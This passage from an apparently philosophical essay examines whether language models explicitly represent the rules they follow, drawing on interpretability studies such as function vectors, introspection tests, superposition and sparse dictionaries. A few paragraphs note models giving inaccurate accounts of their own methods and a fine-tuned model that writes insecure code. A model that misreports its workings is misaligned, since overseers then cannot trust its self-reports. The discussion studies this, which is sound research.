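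The reply is weaker for a language model, because FIXIT's look-up routine treats all rules alike, while a model may do a familiar task without following the text, as in the addition experiment by Barman and colleagues. A researcher should therefore try edits that training is unlikely to have prepared the model for, such as replacing "a city" with "a river longer than 500 kilometres". If the model's answers change to fit each edit, the text explains its behaviour.

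A written rule can meet the criterion, though Cummins would also ask whose representation the text is. A critic could say that the language model reads the rule, as the interpreter does, and that the assistant answering in French only executes it, as the chess system does. But the network that switches to French can also translate the rule, or point out that it conflicts with another line of the prompt, which makes it closer to FIXIT with (R) in its database.

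An instruction doesn't meet the criterion just by being in the prompt. Suppose a user finds the line about French in a novel and asks whether its grammar is correct. The model now represents the same sentence without executing it, so something else inside the model must determine which task it performs.

### A vector that starts a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a state that does this for simple tasks. They used prompts that contain examples but no rule, such as "hot: cold, big: small, early:", where the model has to work out that it should give the opposite. Their method has four steps:

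1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average each attention head's output at the last token, just before the answer.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. Then replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and pick the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J they picked 10 of 448.
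4. Add up those heads' averages for the task.

The result is the task's *function vector*:

**v** = sum of the chosen heads' average outputs on the task.

Todd and colleagues added the function vector to the activations at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. They tested this on prompts whose examples had shuffled answers and on prompts with no examples. The figures are averages over six tasks, including opposites, capitals and translation into French.

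| Model | What the researchers added | Accuracy with shuffled examples | Accuracy with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Nothing | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J | Average activations of a whole layer | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J | Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Nothing | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The percentages are shares of the questions that the model answers correctly when it has ten good examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of x, I usually", GPT-J produced the opposite of x 61.1% of the time with the vector for opposites and never without it. With the French vector, the model completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours".

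A function vector specifies which task to perform, and later layers perform it. The vector's effect falls sharply if the researcher adds it in a late layer, where too few layers remain to carry out the task. Todd and colleagues compare it to a reference that a program uses to call a function. The reference determines which function runs but doesn't contain the function's steps.

The vectors do have some internal structure. Given a list of countries, a model can copy the first one, copy the last one or give the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues combined the vectors for these three tasks to make one for a fourth:

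**v**(capital of last) = **v**(copy last) + **v**(capital of first) − **v**(copy first).

The combined vector got 60% of the capitals right. A vector extracted directly from examples of the fourth task got 15%, and the model got 32% from ten examples. The same method failed for translating the last word of a list into French, where the combined vector scored 6% and the model scored 45% from ordinary examples. Where the method works, the state for a rule seems to have one part for which item to use and another for what to do with it. This state has more structure than a plain label, and it resembles what Pylyshyn required of an explicit encoding. But each part could be a label for a separate procedure in the weights, and Todd and colleagues suggest something similar.

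A premise should also be available when other processes need it, and function vectors may not be. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that the effective vectors come from the colon just before the answer, and that vectors extracted elsewhere in the prompt mostly don't work. The vectors therefore look more like a signal that appears when an answer is due than a rule the model keeps available. The paper also reports that function vectors failed to start tasks in Gemma 3 models when the prompt had no examples, so the method doesn't work everywhere.

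### Instructions and examples

If a model has one representation of the rule "give the capital of the country", it should arrive at the same representation whether it reads that instruction or sees Japan paired with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 50 tasks by extracting function vectors from short written instructions as well as from examples. In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50%.

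The two kinds of vector came from mostly different heads. The lists of the 20 most important heads for each kind had seven heads in common in models with 3 billion weights and four in models with 8 billion. Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding one, which suggests they carry different information, although in some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much as adding both. Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples produce partly overlapping mechanisms and no common representation, at least as far as function vectors can show, but they acknowledge that they can't prove none exists.

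The overlap is ten times what chance would produce. The 8-billion-weight models have 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 20 would share 0.4 heads on average. Different heads can also deliver the same content. In the shared heads, the activations for instructions and examples were more alike in later layers, so the two kinds of prompt may converge on similar content.

Another of their results supports the view that these vectors select a procedure without containing it. Instruction vectors work much better in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. When Davidson and colleagues added vectors from such models to the versions from before that fine-tuning, three of the earlier versions became much more accurate. Those versions could evidently already perform the tasks but lacked a good way of getting from the instruction to the right procedure.

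### Heads that handle abstract patterns

Capitals and opposites depend on particular words, so a model may have learnt each pair separately. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied rules that apply to any words. The prompt gives the model two complete examples of a pattern, and the model has to finish a third. In the pattern ABA the last word repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. Llama3-70B got 95% of these right with randomly chosen words.

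Their main experiment used pairs of prompts like these:

| Prompt | Pattern | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| cat dog cat, cup pen cup, sun moon … | ABA | sun |
| dog cat cat, pen cup cup, moon sun … | ABB | sun |

Both prompts call for "sun". If an attention head's output stands for the word "sun", copying it from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If it stands for "the word in the second place", the first prompt's answer should shift towards "moon". Yang and colleagues found heads with this second effect, and their evidence points to three stages:

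- In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* mark the last word of each example according to which earlier word it matches.
- In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use those marks to predict whether the missing word is an A or a B.
- In later layers, *retrieval heads* fetch the word that has that role in the unfinished example.

When Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any of these types, the probability of the right answer soon fell to nearly zero. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result. Small transformers that learn only this task also develop symbol abstraction heads, according to *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026).

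A head's score as a symbolic induction head had a correlation of 0.82 with its score as a source of function vectors, so these are largely the same heads. At least for this task, a function vector therefore encodes the role of the missing word, rather than being an arbitrary tag. The abstraction is imperfect, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still carry some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models reason better about some subjects than others.

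The experiment can't show that the model represents the whole pattern. With only one word missing, "the next word is an A" and "the pattern is ABA" lead to the same answer. Longer patterns would separate these two possibilities. ABAB and ABAA have the same third word, so a state just before that word should differ between the two patterns if it represents the whole rule, but not if it represents only the next step.

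### Stating a rule without following it

None of these experiments asked the model to state its rule. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) compares how well models define a concept with how well they use it, treating a concept as a set of rules, such as the rules for what counts as a haiku. A model has Potemkin understanding if it correctly answers questions that would prove understanding in a person, but then misapplies the concept in ways a person would not.

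Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. On concepts they had defined correctly, they misclassified about 27% of examples, where guessing would misclassify half. (The paper reports this as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that 1 means chance.) The models also failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example or edit one. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme.

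Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers. This seems too strong for writing poems, since many people can define a sonnet and spot a bad rhyme but can't write a sonnet. In Cummins's terms, GPT-4o could use the rule to judge a poem but could not execute the rule. The classification failures are harder to excuse, because someone who has the definition only needs to check the example against it. However, the study did not systematically compare the models with people. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates may not apply to current ones.

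*HERO'S JOURNEY (2026)* uses text games to test whether people and models can work out hidden rules. Players who could state the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.85 for people and 0.54 across 48 combinations of model and task. Stating a rule and following it are thus connected in models, but more loosely than in people. Some models may have succeeded by looking back at earlier examples, without finding the rule.

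A model can also be wrong about how it does a task it performs well. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic’s Claude Thinks* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't carry when it adds 36 and 59, but describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one when asked how it got the answer. The model has a rule for adding that it doesn't use to add, which is more exact than saying, as the newsletter does, that it "had no idea how it was done". It presumably learnt to explain addition from people's explanations and to add by predicting the answers to sums, and nothing in that training required its explanation to match its method. The model may well be able to reason with the carrying rule, for example to find a mistake in a child's homework. A researcher who tested only whether the rule was available as a premise would then wrongly conclude that the model adds by carrying.

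### Following a rule without stating it

The model fine-tuned to answer in French has the opposite problem, since it follows a rule it has never read. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) created such a case by training Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learnt from recipes in which Agarwal had replaced these ingredients, for example butter with olive oil. The other learnt from a reward that increased with the number of the five ingredients left out. The training prompts never mentioned the rule. Agarwal then asked about 100 new dishes.

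| | Before training | Trained on altered recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own ingredient list contains none of the five | 4% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Number of the five that it names as ones it would avoid | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Its list for a traditional chef includes at least one of the five | 93% | 35.7% | 13.7% |

The models learnt to follow the rule but almost never named the ingredients they were avoiding. Adding 20 training examples in which the model listed all five ingredients as ones it avoids made no difference.

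The last row suggests why. The rule was about the model's own recipes, but the models also left the ingredients out when describing what a chef would use. They had learnt something closer to "don't write 'butter'" than to "don't cook with butter". Asking a model to name the ingredients it avoids is therefore an unfair test of self-knowledge, because it would have to write the very words that training has suppressed. A question that supplies the word, such as "Would you use butter in this dish?", would be fairer.

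Agarwal reads the fall from 0.48 as the loss of an ability to report, but the untrained model had no such rule to report, so the relevant result is the near-zero scores after training. When asked which ingredients it would use, the trained model did predict its own recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for always giving the usual answer for each ingredient. Predicting ingredients also falls short of stating the rule, since the model may simply be producing a list of ingredients in the way it has learnt to. All these results come from one fairly small model and one set of ingredients.

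Other fine-tuned models have described what training did to them. In a 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises, a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure", although nobody had trained it to describe itself. The model appears to pass the test of stating its rule with no text to quote.

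A model may need very little internal machinery for this. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) kept a model's original weights fixed and trained only a small addition of the simplest kind, called *rank-1*, which responds to a single direction in the activations and changes them along a single direction. The resulting models described their new behaviour, and adding one fixed vector to the activations reproduced nearly all of the effect. A vector that pushes the model towards carelessness in general could affect both its code and how it describes itself, without any internal statement such as "if asked for code, make it insecure". A rule with a condition, like the one about cities, would be harder to explain this way. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that different tasks had independent representations, which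 is evidence against a general ability to look up whatever the model learned in training.

A model's description of itself, such as "helpful and cautious", may also be true only because it is true of most models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' verbal self-descriptions fit other models about as well as the models that gave them. The descriptions were very stable when the researchers asked again, so random variation can't explain this. This matters less when training has given one model an unusual habit, such as answering in French when asked about cities.

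### Correct reports and their causes

A model's accurate description of its own unusual habit may not depend on the mechanism behind the habit. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe how this could happen. Training might give the model a tendency to answer in French, and the model's report might depend on that tendency. Or the same training might separately teach the model to write "I use French for cities". The report is correct in both cases, but in the second it doesn't depend on the tendency it describes. Betley and colleagues had acknowledged that they couldn't tell which had happened in their models.

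The difference matters for predicting the model's later behaviour. If further training changed the habit to German, a report that depended on the habit would change too, but a separately learnt report might still mention French.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the difference inside a model. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with a hidden rule for weighing five features of a product. If a character gives noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of −50, and each feature runs from 0 to 1, then a washing machine with noise 0.2 and price 0.9 scores

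−100 × 0.2 − 50 × 0.9 = −65.

One with noise 0.6 and price 0.3 scores −75, so the character prefers the first. The researchers chose the weights at random, so the model couldn't infer them from common sense, and they showed the model only the choices. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it had weighed each feature.

| Stage of training | Correlation of the model's choices with the hidden rule | Correlation of its reports with its choices |
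|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model could follow the rules long before it could report them. Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained additions layer by layer and found that the information about preferences lay five or six layers earlier in the later version, the one that could report its preferences. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it becomes available before the layers that produce the words. Training only the first 10 to 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers gave more accurate reports than training later layers as well, which supports this suggestion. The preferences guided choices in both versions but were available for reports in only one, which fits Andy Clark's idea that information becomes more explicit as more processes can use it.

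Atkinson and colleagues then made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered most for one task were also far more effective at restoring the other. So the accurate reports seem to share a cause with the choices, and the researchers could detect this without reading the reports.

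The measure is too rough to judge a single model, because the two groups' scores overlap. Some accurate models had low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that one of these might be a "correct confabulator", which gives a true report through an unrelated process. They also supplied the form of the rule, a weighted sum, and asked the model only for five numbers, one per feature. The model didn't have to discover that its choices followed a weighted sum, whereas a model that used French in response to cities would have to discover that cities were the trigger.

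With a single model, this test requires an intervention. A researcher could look for a state that makes the fine-tuned model answer questions about cities in French, and change it so that the model answers in German. With that change still in place, the researcher would ask the model in a new conversation which language it uses for cities. If it still answers "French", its original report was correct but did not depend on that state. If it answers "German", the state may affect both the model's answers and its report, or the change may have made the word "German" more likely everywhere. Asking which language the model uses for questions about rivers would help to tell these apart, because that answer should change only in the second case.

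## Why the criterion is hard to apply to distributed representations

A researcher can change the state behind the French-speaking model's habit only if the habit depends on something that can be changed by itself. Cummins's criterion rests on the same assumption. It applies to one instruction at a time and requires structural features that a researcher can identify, that represent the instruction, and that account for the capacity to execute it. FIXIT's stored rule about the plug easily meets the criterion because it is a separate line of text.

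In a network with distributed representations, naming the whole network as the relevant feature doesn't explain why it executes this instruction in particular, because all the weights together account equally well for everything the network does. Trying to pick out a smaller part can fail in three ways. There may be no separate part, the part may represent something other than the rule, or it may carry several rules at once. A method that solves one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

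### Sixteen propositions in 73 numbers

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) describes a small network built to show how a system can store knowledge without storing each item separately. The network classifies 16 propositions as true or false, among them "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fleas". Eight input units encode the animal and eight encode the attribute, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. The inputs feed four hidden units, which feed one output unit. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, there are 16 × 4 + 4 = 68 weights. The hidden and output units also have one bias each, for a total of 73 parameters. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

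Ramsey and colleagues said that no part of this network belongs to any one proposition, and a count based on their input codes confirms it. A weight from an input unit can affect an answer only when that unit is on.

| Part of the network | Numbers | Propositions it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from animal units 1 and 2, which are on for every animal | 8 | 16 |
| Weights from animal units 3 and 4 (fish) | 8 | 5 |
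| Weights from animal units 5 and 6 (cats) | 8 | 5 |
| Weights from animal units 7 and 8 (dogs) | 8 | 6 |
| Weights from attribute units 1 and 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Weights from attribute units 3 and 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Weights from attribute units 5 and 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Weights from attribute units 7 and 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Weights to the output unit, and all the offsets | 9 | 16 |

Eight of the numbers do nothing, and each of the other 65 can affect at least five propositions.

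Ramsey and colleagues thought this was incompatible with the ordinary idea of belief. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. Either fact would show that the butler is lying. We assume that there is a fact about which belief led Clouseau to this conclusion, and that he could forget about the hotel and still remember the train. They held that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's stored proposition about dogs and fur helped to produce a particular answer. They argued only that if human memory works this way, there are no such things as beliefs.

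### Adding a seventeenth proposition

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". They reported that its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and that none of the differences corresponded to the new proposition.

That is true of the weights that training happened to produce, but a researcher could have added the new proposition to the first network by changing only the eight idle weights. The code for "eggs" is 11001000, which turns on attribute units 1 and 2, and none of the original 16 propositions uses those units. For each hidden unit, the researcher can set the two idle weights so that "Fish have eggs" produces exactly the same total input as "Fish have gills". The output will then also be the same, which means above 0.9, because "Fish have gills" is true. The other 16 answers can't change, because the two units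 are off for all of them. Restoring the old weights would therefore remove only the new proposition.

This method works only because "eggs" has its own input units. "Cats have legs" does not, so it could not be added this way. The eight weights also don't specifically represent the fact that fish have eggs, because they would affect the answer to "Dogs have eggs" as well. They are more like the entry for a single word in Evans's invented language. Still, the example shows that how separately a network stores its knowledge depends on how the inputs are coded and how training proceeds, so it can't be determined from the number of units involved alone.

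Sharing weights also helps a network generalize. The first network correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although neither was in its training set. A list of 16 separate entries would not have covered either sentence.

### Activation patterns as separate parts

Critics suggested to Ramsey and colleagues that the propositions might have separate codes that are hard to see. For example, a word processor can scatter the sentences of a text across a computer's memory, but someone who knows the system can erase just one. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a code in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but thought that critics had to give some reason to expect one.

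A network's beliefs might be found in its activations. When the input is "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units have the activations 21, 75, 73 and 12 (apparently percentages), and each of the other propositions has its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these patterns don't last. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they weren't thinking about it, whereas a network has only one pattern at a time. They also didn't accept that the belief might be the network's lasting *disposition* to produce the pattern, because they saw no way for one such disposition to help cause an answer while another stayed inactive, as can happen with Clouseau's beliefs.

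This reply works better for beliefs than for instructions, because a state that represents an instruction needs to exist only while the system is executing it. A function vector lasts no longer than the processing of a prompt, and Cummins recommended looking for representations in the running system. The activation patterns have a different weakness. The network also produces one for "Cats have gills", which it rejects, so a pattern seems to stand for the proposition the network is judging. The pattern need not contain anything that corresponds to a rule for judging.

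Clusters of patterns, like the bands in the logic network, are also separate, while the weights may not be. Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, advised caution about clusters that match grammatical categories. Steven Finch and Nick Chater had obtained meaningful categories of the same kind from simple statistics about which words occur near each other. A cluster may therefore reflect the statistics of the input, regardless of how the network uses that input.

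### Rules as approximations

Even if a researcher finds a separate part that explains a capacity, the content of that part might not be the rule. Smolensky (1988) gave a general reason to expect this in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. On his view, a network's units stand for features finer than the concepts we use to describe the task, and its connections act as *soft constraints*, each making some outcome more or less likely. Rules stated in our concepts can describe what the network does under ideal conditions, but its actual behaviour will usually depart from them.

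A chess-playing network could work like this. It adds up the following numbers and moves its queen if the total is positive:

- It is early in the game: +3.
- The queen's path is clear: +1.
- An enemy piece could attack the queen: −2.
- Another piece has a good move: −3.

Early in the game with a clear path, the total is 4 and the queen comes out. If an enemy piece could attack it, the total drops to 2 and the queen still comes out. If, in addition, another piece has a good move, the total drops to −1 and the queen does not move. An observer who saw mostly ordinary openings would say that the network follows Cummins's rule "if it is early in the game then deploy the queen". But no part of the network has that content, and the +3 is only one of several considerations.

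In this case the network fails an earlier condition too, because it doesn't execute the observer's rule. It executes the weighted sum, which happens to agree with the rule most of the time. Smolensky's view therefore threatens weak representation as well as strong. How far the threat extends is an empirical matter. The network that adds modulo 113 is right on every pair of numbers, so a rule can describe a trained network exactly. (Smolensky also treated the conscious use of rules as a separate case. A law or a scientific principle exists in words so that different people, including novices, can apply it in the same way.)

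According to Ramsey and colleagues, Smolensky compared the relation between networks and symbolic models to that between quantum and classical mechanics. They thought a better comparison was with caloric, the fluid that scientists once used to explain heat but later concluded did not exist. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* resists their conclusion by arguing that quantum physics didn't vindicate our belief in tables and chairs, but it doesn't follow that there are none. Likewise, even if the most detailed description of a network mentions no rule, a less detailed one may correctly mention one.

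### Do weights represent anything?

The philosopher William Ramsey went further in 1997 and argued that we have no good reason to regard weights as representations. A symbolic program encodes the command for each step in a separate structure, but in a trained network, he wrote, the know-how is "superimposed on all the weights", and no weight encodes a particular command.

O'Brien and Opie (2006), in *How do connectionist networks compute?*, replied with an experiment on networks that name colours. The input is a surface's reflectance spectrum, which is how much light it reflects at each of 61 wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. They trained 20 networks to do this almost perfectly and compared the weights leading to the hidden units in all 190 pairs. The correlations were scattered randomly around zero. This could happen even if the networks worked in similar ways, because the first hidden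 unit in one network may do the same job as the third in another, and a weight-by-weight comparison misses such a match.

They then looked at the full set of weights into one hidden unit, which they called a *fan-in*. In a network with three hidden units, trained on about 25 red, 25 green and 25 blue surfaces, the 61 weights into one unit had nearly the same profile as the average red spectrum. The weights into the other two units resembled the average green and blue spectra.

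This resemblance explains how the network works. For inputs of similar overall size, a hidden unit's weighted sum is highest when the input has the same shape as the weights. Suppose there were three wavelengths instead of 61, and the "red" unit had weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, from the longest wavelength to the shortest.

| Surface | Long, medium and short wavelengths | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.79 |
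| Leaf | 0.2, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.41 |
| Blue paint | 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.26 |

O'Brien and Opie count a process as a computation when the contents of its representations affect how it proceeds. The fan-in's content does this because the resemblance that gives the fan-in its content also determines how strongly the unit responds.

This is a good answer to Ramsey, at least for this network. But on this account, the fan-in weights represent what a typical red surface looks like. The rule would be something like "if the spectrum looks like this, call it red", and the second half depends on the weights from the hidden units to the output, which O'Brien and Opie didn't analyse. The fan-in therefore resembles the belief about unplugged appliances that a non-expert uses to work out what to do. It represents a fact about the world and explains behaviour that fits the rule, but it does not represent the rule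 itself. So O'Brien and Opie can be right that weights represent things even if the network represents its rule only weakly.

Colour may also be an unusually favourable case, because comparing a surface with an average example is a good way to name its colour. Townsend (2023) studied a wider range of networks and found that those that categorised colours developed consistent internal structures that matched human judgements. In simple networks that recognised faces, however, the relations between categories varied from network to network and didn't always reflect intuitive similarities between faces.

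### Three rules in two units

Even a part that does carry a rule may carry other rules too. Networks can store more features than they have units, which researchers call *superposition*. The smallest example has three features and two units. Suppose the features are the colours of a traffic light, and the two units have these activations:

- Red: (1, 0)
- Amber: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Green: (−0.5, −0.87)

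These are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads a colour by multiplying the units' activations by the numbers for that colour, adding the results and ignoring any negative total. When the light is red, red scores 1 and the other colours score −0.5, so the reading is correct. If red and amber are on together, as they are in Britain just before green, each scores 0.5. If all three are on, the activations cancel out to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works best for features that seldom occur together. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn such arrangements when their features are rare enough.

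Now suppose that two more units represent the actions "stop", "slow down" and "go" with the same three directions. Four weights connect the two colour units to the two action units, and each rule contributes to all four weights.

| Rule | Colour unit 1 to action unit 1 | Colour unit 2 to action unit 1 | Colour unit 1 to action unit 2 | Colour unit 2 to action unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If red, stop | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
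| If amber, slow down | 0.25 | −0.43 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| If green, go | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The network contains only the totals. A researcher who wants to remove the rule about red lights can subtract its row or reduce the first weight until a red light has no effect.

| Light | Score for the right action | After subtracting the rule for red | After removing all effect of red |
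|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Amber | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| Green | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 |

Subtracting the row leaves a third of the rule's effect, because the rules for amber and green also respond to a red light. Removing the effect completely weakens the other two rules by a quarter. They still produce the right actions here, but in a network with many more rules per unit, the combined losses could cause wrong answers.

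The totals also don't show that there are three rules. The same four weights are the sum of two pieces, one connecting the first colour unit to the first action unit with a weight of 1.5, and the other connecting the second units in the same way. Someone who saw only the weights would probably choose this simpler description. Only the inputs, which come in three kinds, suggest dividing the weights into three.

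### A program in the geometry

Martin Roth argued that a network can execute a program even if it mixes the instructions together like this, because it only has to preserve the program's functional structure. He held that it can do this geometrically, as long as the right things would happen if parts of the program were different. His view goes back to a 2003 dissertation, *The Role of Programs in Connectionist Explanations of Cognition*, which analysed a network that seemed to have its abilities without running a program.

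The *tensor product* representation, which Smolensky described in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, is a natural test case for the criterion. It represents a structure by combining each item with its role and adding up the results, so every unit can help to carry every item. Suppose two units represent an ordered pair of numbers, one holding their sum and the other their difference, so that (5, 2) becomes (7, 3). A program for swapping the numbers has one instruction to move the first number to second place and another to move the second number to first place. The network can do both at once by reversing the sign of the second unit's value, since (7, −3) is the code for (2, 5).

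The two instructions still correspond to separate pieces of the weights:

| Instruction | Unit 1 to unit 1 | Unit 2 to unit 1 | Unit 1 to unit 2 | Unit 2 to unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the first number to second place | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Move the second number to first place | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If a researcher subtracts the first row, the network turns (7, 3) into (2, 2), the code for the pair (2, 0). The second number has moved to first place, but nothing has moved to second place, as if someone had deleted that line of the program. Unlike the traffic rules, the two instructions don't interfere, because the directions for first and second place are at right angles.

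In a reasonable sense, this network executes the swapping program, although the program's steps don't happen one after another. But the same weights also execute the program "keep the sum and reverse the sign of the difference". In an ordinary computer, the order of events would help to show which program was running. On Roth's account, any causal structure that realises a program's functional structure counts as executing it, so the network executes both.

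Even if Roth is right, a network can execute a program in this sense without representing it strongly. The pieces of the weights make the network swap the numbers, but the network doesn't process them as statements about swapping. Roth's account fits Cummins's E-representation and extends it to more systems.

Roth's dissertation also describes an arrangement that might go further, in which one network stores knowledge and a second runs a learning program. If the second network could read the first one's contents as well as change them, those contents would be data for another process, as the rules in FIXIT's database are.

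### Sparse dictionaries

Ramsey and colleagues had asked for a reason to think that networks contain hidden separate codes. Researchers have since developed several methods for finding such codes. *Sparse dictionary learning* looks for them in the activations. A sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, learns a long list of directions, **d**₁, **d**₂ and so on, and tries to rebuild each activation **h** from only a few of them:

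**h** ≈ f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …, with most of the f's equal to zero.

Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total size of the coefficients f. In the traffic-light example, a dictionary with three directions could represent an amber light as "1 × amber", while the two units need two values, −0.5 and 0.87. The dictionary can have more directions than the network has units, so it can undo superposition.

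Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in 2023 to divide the activity of 512 units in a one-layer language model into 4,096 features, most of which were easier to interpret than the units. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, extended it to the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on any one token.

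The descriptions are incomplete. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how such omissions affect GPT-4's predictions. When they replaced some of its activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, its predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

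The features found also depend on the details of the search. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, with the same data but different random starting values. The dictionaries shared only about 30% of their features. Larger dictionaries often split one feature into several narrower ones, so a network may have no definite number of features. On the MIB benchmark, dictionary features did no better than single units at locating known variables.

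Feature dictionaries have a further limitation for applying Cummins's criterion, and improving them wouldn't remove it. The features describe activations, and most of them stand for something about the text, such as a topic or a grammatical role. A perfect dictionary for the traffic-light network would contain "red", "amber" and "green", as well as "stop", "slow down" and "go" for the action units. It would not contain "if red, stop", because that rule is in the weights between the units.

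### Dividing the weights

Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, divide the weights themselves. In the table of traffic rules, this would mean recovering the first three rows from the last. Their method splits each grid of weights into many simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction and writes to one direction, as each traffic rule does. It imposes three requirements:

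1. The pieces must add up to the original weights.
2. For each input, small helper networks estimate how much each piece matters. The network's output should stay nearly the same when the researchers remove random amounts of the pieces that supposedly don't matter.
3. As few pieces as possible should matter for any one input.

The traffic network would be a hard case for this method. The rules for red and green also respond to an amber light, so reproducing the output for amber exactly takes all three rules, but only two pieces in the simpler division. If the method only has to reproduce the choice of action, one piece is enough in either division. Neither requirement therefore favors the three rules, even though we built them into the network.

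Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including one that passes five features through two units, and it recovered the expected pieces. These networks are far smaller than any useful language model. The method also relies on helper networks to decide which pieces matter, so someone applying it to a larger model would have to check that the helpers aren't performing part of the computation themselves. Powerful probes and maps require the same check.

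Researchers won't always need a special decomposition to find the relevant parts of a language model if small sets of ordinary units, like those in Llama 3.1 8B that track the digits of a sum, explain many of its abilities.

### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network so that its parts are separate from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining parts were about 16 times smaller than those left in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

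One task was to finish a piece of text in Python, a programming language, with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues could follow the whole process:

1. In an early layer, one unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark.
3. The same step copies the value of the second unit to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

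This small circuit still did the task when Gao and colleagues disabled the rest of the model, and the model failed when they removed the circuit's few connections.

A researcher can pick out the features in this circuit and show that they account for the capacity, but the circuit represents only that there is a quotation mark and which kind it is. The connections make the model execute the instruction "close with the same mark that opened the text", but no state represents that instruction. Separating the parts made this easier to see but did not make the representation any stronger.

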